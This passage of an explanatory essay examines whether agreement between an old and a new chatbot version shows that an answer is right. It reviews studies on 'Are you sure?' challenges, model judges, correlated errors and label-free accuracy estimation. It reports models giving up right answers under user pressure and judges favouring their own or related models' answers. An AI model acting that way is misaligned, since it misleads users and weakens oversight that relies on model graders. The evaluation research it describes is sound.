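Likelihood drift is the closest test of using an old version to tell corrections from regressions. It is the logarithm of the old version's perplexity on the new answer minus the logarithm of the new version's perplexity on the same answer. Sheng and Lu found that, over all questions in the four mathematics and programming tests, drift predicted regressions with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.76, depending on the test and the update.

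Using a third model as the checker avoids the problem of a weak predecessor. On MMLU, models of similar size from different developers were often good checkers of each other, even when their accuracy differed little. On TriviaQA, the checker generally had to be clearly more accurate than the model it checked. If the checker shares that model's error, it will assign the wrong answer a high probability and fail to flag it.

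### "Are you sure?"

Many users check an answer by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Prazeres (2025), in *ChatGPT's Performance on Portuguese Medical Examination Questions*, put 74 questions to each of two now outdated models in July 2024 and asked this after every answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 12 of its wrong answers (35%) but changed 24 of its right ones (60%) to wrong, so its total fell from 40 right answers to 28. GPT-4o mini corrected 12 and changed 18 from right to wrong. Neither decline was statistically significant, but there was no sign of a benefit.

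A later study had a better result. In *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, El Natour, Abou Alfa and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 119 questions each in February and March 2025, following each question with "Are you sure?" twice. Between the first and third answers, the chatbots corrected ten wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Microsoft's Copilot made six of the ten corrections, so the other four chatbots together made four corrections and three new errors. The combined number of right answers fell from 491 to 489 after the first "Are you sure?" and rose to 498 after the second.

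The chatbots in this study changed their answers on just 14 of 595 occasions, so users would nearly always have received a confirmation. But a confirmed answer was barely more likely to be right than a first answer. Excluding the image questions that DeepSeek could not process, 86% of first answers were right, compared with 87% of the answers that survived both challenges.

Some models do much worse when challenged. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen model and a Llama model changed 42% and 43% of their right answers to wrong ones, but only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers to right ones. At these rates, a challenge lowers accuracy unless the model initially got fewer than about a quarter of the questions right. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four leading models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions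 and found large differences in how steady their answers were, which accuracy alone did not explain.

The wording of the challenge also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on moral questions and arithmetic. They ran each conversation with and without the user's challenge to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On the moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more to the dispute (22 points) than to the opinion (13 points). Opus 5 did not give way at all, even when its own answers had been divided.

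Models gave way most easily on questions where their answers already varied when Huang and Zhang asked the same question repeatedly. A contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on these questions than on questions where every answer had been the same. A reversal is therefore often a sign that the model's answers already varied, which the woman could also discover by asking her question several times in new conversations, without any pressure.

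On the arithmetic questions, which have right answers, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. A new calculation is a better reason to accept a revision than an apology is, but it doesn't guarantee that the revision is right. When the researchers inserted a written calculation into the conversation, it could make a model keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

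New information helps a model correct itself more than doubt does. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two kinds of reply. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models gave up 17–74% of their right answers, averaged over four tests. When the reply was a reference note containing relevant evidence, they corrected 54–64% of their wrong answers. Presenting the same note as the user's own opinion lowered this to 40–56%.

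If the woman writes "Last time you told me not to have the treatment", she pushes the new version toward the old answer, so a return to it would be weak evidence that the old answer was right. Pasting in the relevant passage of a medical guideline would be a better test, if she can find the right one. The notes in the study did not always help, and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they repaired only 7% to 17% of the wrong answers.

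Training a model to resist pressure may also make it harder to correct. After such training, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 gave up on a fact-checking test fell by 33 percentage points. The share of wrong answers it corrected when Ma and colleagues showed it evidence also fell, by 49 to 54 points. A new version that keeps its answer may therefore have become harder to correct rather than more reliable.

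### The new version as judge

The woman could also show both answers to the new version and ask which is better, but the judge would then have written one of them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined models that ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, whose answers judges put first less than 1% of the time. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so hiding which version wrote which answer would probably not help the woman much.

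Other studies found a less uniform pattern. On one set of questions in *UDA* (2025), the difference between a model's rating of its own answers and other judges' ratings ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and compared each judge's choices when one answer was its own with its choices between answers by other models. A judge that is unsure makes errors in both cases, and this uncertainty accounted for 90% of the apparent self-preference on average. Half of the results that earlier work would have reported as self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

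A judge may also favour models from its own family, which could benefit the old version's answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that process images as well as text. In nine of the 12 pairings of a Qwen-based judge with another Qwen-based model, the judge showed a preference for the related model. The medical study found a similar preference within families, but it included judges' assessments of their own answers, so it does not show whether related models benefited. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that judges can prefer their own family partly because its answers are better. These findings do not show whether a new version would favour its own answer or its predecessor's.

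Even a completely biased judge could look competent. In the same example, a new version that always preferred its own answer would choose correctly in 90 of the 130 cases where one of the two answers is right, or 69%. A judge has to exceed 69% before its verdicts add information beyond the fact that the new version is more accurate.

An updated model asked to choose between the old answer and its own is least likely to choose correctly after a regression. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind, in which a model prefers its own wrong answer. The harmful kind persisted mainly on questions that the judge answered badly, and an updated model that has replaced a right answer with a wrong one is in that position. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem.

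## How much does it prove when two versions agree?

Two versions of a model may make the same mistake, and comparing their answers would not reveal it. If the woman with the thyroid question had received the same advice in autumn as in spring, she might have treated the repeated answer as a second opinion.

In the earlier example, an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. Out of every 100 questions, the two versions give the same answer to 85. Of those shared answers, 76 are right, or 89%, and nine are wrong. That 89% is only four points higher than the new version's accuracy on all questions.

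Agreement would prove much more if the two versions made their errors independently. Both would then be right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the questions and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. With three equally likely wrong options per question, they would give the same wrong answer on a third of that 3%, or 1% of all questions. About 99% of their matching answers (68 in 69) would therefore be right. On yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match, the figure would be 96%.

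The two versions in the example fail on the same questions more often than independent versions would, and when both fail, they more often give the same wrong answer (in 9 of 11 cases, or 82%). The table shows how much each difference weakens agreement as evidence.

| | Both versions wrong | Wrong answers match | Unchanged answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3% | 33% | 99% |
| Same wrong answers, but on unrelated questions | 3% | 82% | 97% |
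| Same questions, but unrelated wrong answers | 11% | 33% | 95% |
| The versions in the example | 11% | 82% | 89% |

The old version's agreement adds little evidence that the new version is right. The new version alone is right in 85 cases and wrong in 15, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1. The old version gives the same answer in 89% of the cases where the new one is right, but also in 60% of the cases where the new one is wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Agreement from an independent version of the same accuracy would multiply them by 12.

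### Why versions repeat each other's errors

Developers often make a new version by training an old one further, so a false belief stored in the old weights can survive the update. Even a version trained from scratch will probably learn from much of the same text as its predecessor. Some models also learn from the outputs of other models, which is called distillation, and can pick up those models' errors along with their abilities.

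Many errors already exist in human writing, and any model may learn them from it. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. In a July 2026 run with ten models, the researchers traced 153 of the wrong answers to their likely origin. Of these, 66% gave an outdated Australian rule, 22% gave a rule from another country, and 12% gave a value that appears in no known rule. Two chatbot versions that both learned mainly from older thyroid guidelines could therefore give the same outdated advice. Live web search raised every model's accuracy, to between 84% and 95%, so an unchanged answer may be stronger evidence that it is correct if the new version has looked up the current rules.

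On some multiple-choice questions, almost every model that answers incorrectly picks the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

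Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages that contained the answers. On three of them it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. For one of these three, it made the same choice even when Bradley showed it only the options. Models can also favour an option because of its letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such a preference when comparing 24 models, but it depended mostly on one very small model.

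Two unrelated models will make the same error if a wrong option is tempting enough. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to subtract this effect. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match anyway. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers still averaged 0.17 among the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 among those whose writing differed most. Part of this excess probably comes from questions that are hard for every model, because the estimate uses each model's overall error rate. Whether two versions inherited an error or both chose the same tempting option matters for explaining the error, but the unchanged answer is equally misleading in either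 case.

Sometimes the models agree because they are right and the answer key is wrong. Bradley examined the results of 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are too rare to explain most shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open models estimate quantities that are hard to look up. They flagged 29 of 529 questions because the models agreed with each other but not with the key. Removing these questions reduced the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

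### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of wrong answers. It covers 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. For every pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong. They then estimated how this rate depends on what the two models have in common.

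| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Wrong answers match | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a shared architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Effect if both models are well above average accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

"Well above average" means one standard deviation above average, and the last row adds up the separate effects that the study reports. On Hugging Face, a common origin mattered more than accuracy, but on Helm, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer. As a result, two strong models from different companies on Helm typically agreed on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company.

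Closely related models can make nearly identical errors. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which can process images, is built on the language model Llama 3.1 70B. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. The highest rate Kim and colleagues mention, 99.87%, was between a Google model and one from the company Writer, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A different brand name therefore does not guarantee a different model.

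The 89% in the example depends on how often the two versions' wrong answers match. If they matched 60% of the time, as in the average Helm pair, 92% of the unchanged answers would be right. If they matched 97% of the time, as in the Llama pair, 88% would be.

Models may also be confident in an error they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions from GPQA. When both developers' models chose the same wrong option, their confidence averaged about 0.85 and 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample was too small to show that they shared more errors than chance would produce, but *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 did so on all three of its data sets.

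Shared errors also inflate scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used each developer's most accurate model as a judge and counted other models' answers as right if they matched the judge's. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own developer. In the example, the new version would mark 85% of the old version's answers as right, when only 80% are. It would wrongly reject the 4% that the update changed from right to wrong, but accept the 9% that both versions get wrong.

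### Adjusting agreement for chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce. If *a* is accuracy and each question has *k* options:

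expected agreement = *a* old × *a* new + (1 − *a* old) × (1 − *a* new) / (*k* − 1)

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

An adjusted agreement of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. In the example, with four options per question, the expected agreement is 69% and the observed agreement is 85%. The adjusted agreement is (0.85 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) = 0.52.

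An older measure, error consistency, ignores which wrong answer a model gives. Two models that are always wrong get its highest score even if they never give the same answer. The new measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement. In its full form, it also uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options, so *a* becomes the average probability of the right option. Suppose one version gives two options 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%. Their top choices differ, but answers drawn at random from these probabilities would match about half the time, so the measure records about 50% agreement instead of zero.

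Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two tests. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. More accurate models had higher adjusted agreement, meaning their errors were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and it was not clearly absent in a few models with a different architecture.

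The researchers left out pairs of models from the same developer, because distillation or continued training could make such models alike for other reasons. So their result doesn't show how alike two successive versions are. It does suggest that as models improve, they will have a larger proportion of their remaining errors in common. An unchanged answer can still become more reliable, since better versions make fewer errors in total.

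Answers may also converge when a question has no right answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for free choices such as a colour or a dance. The answers became somewhat more conventional across successive releases from six developers. The trend was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the study compared only models of similar size.

The measure also predicts which models a judge will favour. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice form of the test (51% against 41%).

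### How many opinions are two versions worth?

Statisticians express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of independent opinions. Suppose *n* models each have the error rate *e*, and score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation. The average of *n* independent scores has the variance *e*(1 − *e*) / *n*. If every pair of models has the error correlation *ρ*, the variance is larger:

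variance = *e*(1 − *e*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) / *n*

This equals the variance for a smaller number of independent models:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The opinions of *n* models count as *n* independent opinions if their errors are uncorrelated, and as only one if the correlation is 1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to ten judges that chose the better of two responses, made by giving each of five small open models two kinds of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges.

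For two versions, the correlation follows from how often each is wrong and how often both are. In the example, both are wrong on 11% of the questions, compared with 3% if their errors were independent:

*ρ* = (0.11 − 0.03) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.56

The two versions are therefore worth 2 / (1 + 0.56), or about 1.3 opinions. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, the formula is exact for average error rates only if all the models' errors have the same variance. The two versions are close enough in accuracy that an exact calculation also gives 1.3.

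The effective number doesn't measure how likely an answer is to be right, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote either. It is also the same whether or not two wrong answers match. The last two rows of the table at the start of this section both have a correlation of 0.56, but 95% of the unchanged answers are right in one and 89% in the other.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of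 the time. People disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the errors are debatable. But even on questions where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Letting the models reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

Adding more models cannot make up for a high correlation, because the effective number of independent answers never exceeds 1 / *ρ*. At a correlation of 0.39, that limit is 2.6. Repeated answers from a single model count for even less. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Asking one version repeatedly shows how steady its answer is, but it hardly tests whether the answer is right.

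Three of the strongest judges tested by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent opinions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher error correlation, 0.77, in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

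### Do relatives err more alike than strangers?

Studies disagree on whether two models from one family share more errors than two from rival companies, though it seems natural that they would. Kim and colleagues found that they do, and so did *SynthAVE* (2026), in which 21 judges checked labels for products in online shops. Kohli found only a small difference. Hossain and colleagues, who compared three Gemini models with rivals, found no difference, and Fortuna and Bertalanič also found none.

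| Task | Error correlation within families | Between families |
|---|---|---|
| Checking product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Judging whether a sentence follows | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Choosing the better response | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Estimating quantities | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last row is not comparable with the others because it concerns the size and direction of errors in numerical estimates. A few questions with extremely large or small answers also raise the correlation between models in that row. Without their influence, the correlation is about 0.65.

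The estimation study did find a higher correlation between models of the same generation (0.87) than between all other pairs (0.82). Its averages imply that models from the same family but different generations correlated at about 0.82, no more than unrelated models. This is the contrary evidence most relevant to updates, because an updated model usually belongs to a new generation. However, nearly all the same-family pairs were Qwen models, the cross-generation pairs often differed in size too, and the study included no leading commercial models.

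The other rows provide weaker evidence about updates. Kohli's two same-family pairs, GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick with Llama 4 Scout, are models from the same generation rather than successive versions. The product-label study seems to count some single models as several judges because they were given different prompts, which would raise the correlation within families. A small experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of shared weights. They trained the same Qwen model twice as a judge, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

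A rival company's model is not always a better second opinion than an old version. The most strongly correlated pair Kohli found was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found their lowest correlations, averaging 0.07, between leading commercial models and small open ones. But small models are also wrong more often, so adding them does not necessarily improve the result. A majority vote of the three strongest judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 large and small models.

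### Measurements on successive versions

Few studies directly measure how often successive versions get the same questions wrong, and the most useful figures come from small models released in 2023. Echterhoff and colleagues report both versions' accuracies and the share of all questions on which the new version regressed. Subtracting these regressions from the new version's errors leaves the questions that both versions got wrong. PIQA questions have only two options, so two wrong answers must match, and the figures also show how often an unchanged answer was right.

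| Update | New version right overall | Unchanged answers right | Expected with independent errors | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 80.9% | 0.34 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 78.8% | 82.0% | 91.6% | 0.54 |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 75.5% | 81.6% | 90.1% | 0.45 |
| Llama 1 to 2 | 74.8% | 82.3% | 89.8% | 0.39 |

In three of the four updates, an unchanged answer was three to eight percentage points more likely to be right than the new version's average answer. For Phi 1.5, whose predecessor was weak, an unchanged answer was no more likely to be right than average. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best continuation of a text, the same calculation gives correlations between 0.34 and 0.64, a range that includes the running example's 0.56. But training both versions on the same examples before each test may have made their errors more alike than those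 of ordinary chatbot versions.

Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that repeating an error can be better than making a new one, because users may have learned to work around the old error. But their remedy for regressions, which trains the new version to imitate the old one, made agreement weaker evidence that an answer was right. Agreement between Llama 1 and Llama 2 on PIQA multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.6 with ordinary training and by 1.3 with imitation training.

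An update can also change a model's errors considerably. In Bradley's comparison of 37 models, the wrong answers of Llama 3 70B Instruct were unusually different from those of the other models, including its direct successor, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared Llama 3.3 with two Llama 4 models and found that the overlap in failures depended on the task. On competition mathematics, all three failed on 5 of the 14 problems that at least one of them got wrong. On five-digit multiplication, the overlap was only 0.7%, perhaps because slips in long calculations are more random than false beliefs. These figures count shared failures, whether or not the wrong answers matched.

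For current chatbots, there is little evidence beyond small samples, such as the thyroid scenarios of Effraimidis and colleagues. Gemini gave the same answer in 2024 and 2025 in five of the 12 scenarios. Three of those five answers were correct according to the guidelines, and the other two were wrong in both years.

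## Can agreement between versions measure accuracy?

An auditor may have both versions' answers to hundreds of questions like the woman's, but no answer key. The auditor can easily count how often the versions agree. If that count showed how accurate each version is, the auditor could tell whether the update was an improvement without marking any answers.

### Two versions are not enough

Suppose all the questions are yes-or-no questions. The old version is right on 80% of them, the new one is right on 85%, and the two agree on 85%. Corrections then make up 10% of the questions and regressions 5%. If someone exchanges the names "old" and "new", every correction becomes a regression, but the agreement stays the same:

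| | Actual update | Names exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 80% | 85% |
| New version right | 85% | 80% |
| Corrections | 10% | 5% |
| Regressions | 5% | 10% |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |

An auditor who knows only the last row can't tell which column is true. Seeing the individual answers doesn't help either, because either version could be entirely correct. The change in accuracy could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 15.

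Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, whereas two who always agree could both be entirely right or entirely wrong. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one version is wrong whenever the two differ. With a churn of 15%, their error rates must add up to at least 15%, so at least one version has an error rate of 7.5% or more.

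*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes an alarm based on such reasoning. It checks whether several models could all meet a required standard, given how often each model gave each answer. GPT-4's answers in the prime-number test would set it off. Of the 1,000 numbers, the March version called about 640 prime and the June version only 13. Suppose each version must get more than half of the primes and more than half of the composites right. The June version can do so only if the test contains at most 25 primes. The March version, with about 360 "composite" answers, can do so only if the test contains more than about 280 primes. At least one version must therefore fall short, but the alarm doesn't show which. It also doesn't go off when all the models fail in the same way.

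To choose between the two columns, the auditor needs either some marked answers or an outside assumption. Assuming that newer versions are better could be wrong, because Qwen3 was worse at law than its predecessor.

### What a third model adds

Suppose a third model answers the same yes-or-no questions. Assume that the three models make their errors independently, and that each is as likely to be wrong when the right answer is "yes" as when it is "no". Two models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

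agreement = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 turns it into a simple product:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1) × (2*a*₂ − 1)

Let *x* stand for 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and let *q* stand for 2 × agreement − 1. The three pairs then give three equations, *q*₁₂ = *x*₁*x*₂, *q*₁₃ = *x*₁*x*₃ and *q*₂₃ = *x*₂*x*₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the first model:

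*x*₁² = *q*₁₂ × *q*₁₃ / *q*₂₃

If the pairs agree on 71%, 74% and 78% of the questions, the values of *q* are 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56. So *x*₁² is 0.36, *x*₁ is 0.6, and the first model is right 80% of the time. The same steps, which need no answer key, give 85% for the second model and 90% for the third.

But *x*₁ could also be −0.6, because models that are right 20%, 15% and 10% of the time would agree exactly as often. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) describes this ambiguity and resolves it by assuming that most of the models do better than chance. A more general method allows each model's accuracy to differ between questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no". *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proves that this method still leaves two solutions, one of which is the truth. The method has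 to find seven unknowns, namely the share of questions whose answer is "yes" and two accuracies for each of the three models. Three models can answer a question in eight ways, and the shares of these eight patterns give seven independent numbers. That is just enough to solve for the unknowns, so little is left over for testing whether the errors are independent.

The formula also works for questions with *k* options if the auditor replaces 2*a* − 1 with (*k* × *a* − 1) / (*k* − 1) and applies the same conversion to the agreement. This requires wrong answers to be spread evenly over the wrong options, which they rarely are.

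### How shared errors distort the estimates

Suppose the three models behave as before on 90% of the questions but all fail together on the remaining tenth. Their accuracies fall, but their agreement rises to 74%, 77% and 80%, because on yes-or-no questions two wrong answers always match. The formula then gives estimates that are about ten points too high:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
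|---|---|---|
| First model | 72% | 82% |
| Second model | 76.5% | 87% |
| Third model | 81% | 91% |

Applying the formula to two successive versions and one outside model distorts the estimates differently and can rank the most accurate model last. Suppose the versions are right 80% and 85% of the time and agree on 85% of the questions, as in the example with the exchanged names. The outside model is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. The formula estimates the versions' accuracy at 89% and 95%, and the outside model's at 81%.

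The two versions can be ranked even if their errors aren't independent of each other, because the ranking depends only on how often each agrees with the outside model. That model agrees with the new version on 78% of the questions and with the old one on 74%. An auditor who only wants to know which version is better needs an outside model that doesn't share more errors with one version than with the other. If shared errors added four points to its agreement with the old version, the two versions would look equally accurate.

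The estimate is also distorted when the models make more errors on one kind of question. If three models are right on 95% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and 65% of those whose answer is "no", and the test has equal numbers of both, their accuracy is 80%. The simple formula gives nearly 84%, because their errors fall mostly on the "no" questions and so coincide more often. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) sets out the algebra behind this mistake, and Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues reject an earlier formula by Platanios as incorrect.

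### From doctors to image classifiers

Estimating accuracy without an answer key is an old problem. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate doctors' error rates in reviewing patients' charts. Their method starts with a provisional answer key based on the doctors' own judgements and uses it to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then creates a new key that gives more weight to the more reliable doctors, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a test for a disease that no existing test can diagnose with certainty. They sometimes apply several tests to different populations, assuming that each test is equally accurate in all of them.

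Platanios and colleagues added logical constraints. If one program classifies a phrase as a city and another as an animal, at least one is wrong. On four data sets, this method estimated accuracies to within a few percentage points. Chatbot answers can contradict each other in a similar way. If a version answers that the woman's cancer is low-risk, that low-risk cancers don't need radioactive iodine, and that she needs it, at least one of these answers is wrong.

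A simpler approach takes the agreement itself as an estimate of accuracy. This works surprisingly well for some image classifiers of the same design that start their training from different random numbers. Applied to an update, it gives the right result only if shared errors and corrections happen to be equally common:

agreement − new version's accuracy = shared errors − corrections

The updates that Echterhoff and colleagues measured on PIQA show how large the gap can be:

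| Update | Agreement | New version's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | 76.9% | 74.8% |

Errors of two to six points are too large for judging an update that changes accuracy by one or two points. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) encountered the same weakness when they checked one model against another in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*. Agreement overstates accuracy if the checking model makes similar mistakes, so they trained groups of checking models to disagree with the original wherever it was probably wrong.

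Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used agreement differently. They wanted to predict how well image classifiers would do on unfamiliar data, such as photographs taken in fog, when they had right answers only for familiar data. For many pairs of models, they compared agreement on the familiar images with agreement on the unfamiliar ones. After conversion to positions on the bell curve (z), the points often lay close to a straight line. The models' accuracies lay close to nearly the same line:

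z(accuracy on unfamiliar data) = slope × z(accuracy on familiar data) + constant

Agreement alone is therefore enough to estimate the slope and the constant. For satellite images, the agreement line predicts that a model with 84% accuracy on familiar images will have 80% accuracy on unfamiliar ones, while the line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 78%.

The relationship held on six of the eight main data sets, and there the method's average error was at most two percentage points. It failed on images of cancer tissue and on photographs from wildlife cameras, but the auditor could have noticed this without knowing the right answers, because agreement didn't follow a line there either. The two lines also matched only for neural networks, not for older kinds of classifier.

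Snapshots from a single training run also lay on the agreement line, so the method isn't limited to unrelated models. But it needs graded answers to familiar questions to start from. The experiments mostly tested image classifiers, so they don't show that the method would work for chatbot updates.

### Two studies in which agreement tracked accuracy

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on eye charts showing the letter E turned in four directions. Each model ran in a fast mode and a thinking mode, for eight combinations in all. The study used the most common answer for each letter as a substitute answer key and measured how often each combination agreed with it. This agreement had a correlation of 0.998 with true accuracy. GPT in fast mode had 97.2% agreement and 97.0% accuracy, while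 Gemini in fast mode had 44.2% agreement and 43.0% accuracy.

The result is partly circular because each combination helped form the key it was compared with. The accuracies also ranged from 43% to 97%, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. Grok's accuracy in fast mode was 64.1%, but its agreement with the majority was 67.7%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. An error of that size could hide the effect of an ordinary update.

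Wasif and colleagues also warn that the method works only if the most common answer is usually correct. Two of the four models failed almost completely in fast mode on a chart where every E pointed up. Claude usually read the letters as pointing down, whereas most of Gemini's errors across all the charts were to the right, so the two probably didn't often outvote the correct answer together. A model's agreement with itself was a much worse guide to accuracy. Gemini in fast mode gave the same direction for every letter in 96% of the trials with uniform charts, although it was usually wrong.

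*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared agreement with accuracy across tasks instead of models. Three models inferred people's race, religious sect or caste from their names in eight settings. Settings with higher agreement nearly always had higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But agreement was 4 to 14 points higher than accuracy in the five American settings and in Lebanon, and 4 and 12 points lower in the two Indian settings.

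Agreement can thus help a researcher decide whether models suit a task at all, but choosing between two versions for the same task is harder. In Dasanaike's larger comparison of 35 models, Qwen3.8-27B was less accurate than Qwen3.5-27B in all four American states, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Accuracy varied by more than that across the five American settings, and there too agreement was off by up to 14 points.

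### The majority as a substitute answer key

In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), agreement between models made their answers look more reliable than they were. Three models diagnosed why students had gone wrong in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnoses that two human raters had settled on. The task was hard for people too, since the raters reached only about 0.59 with each other before they resolved their differences.

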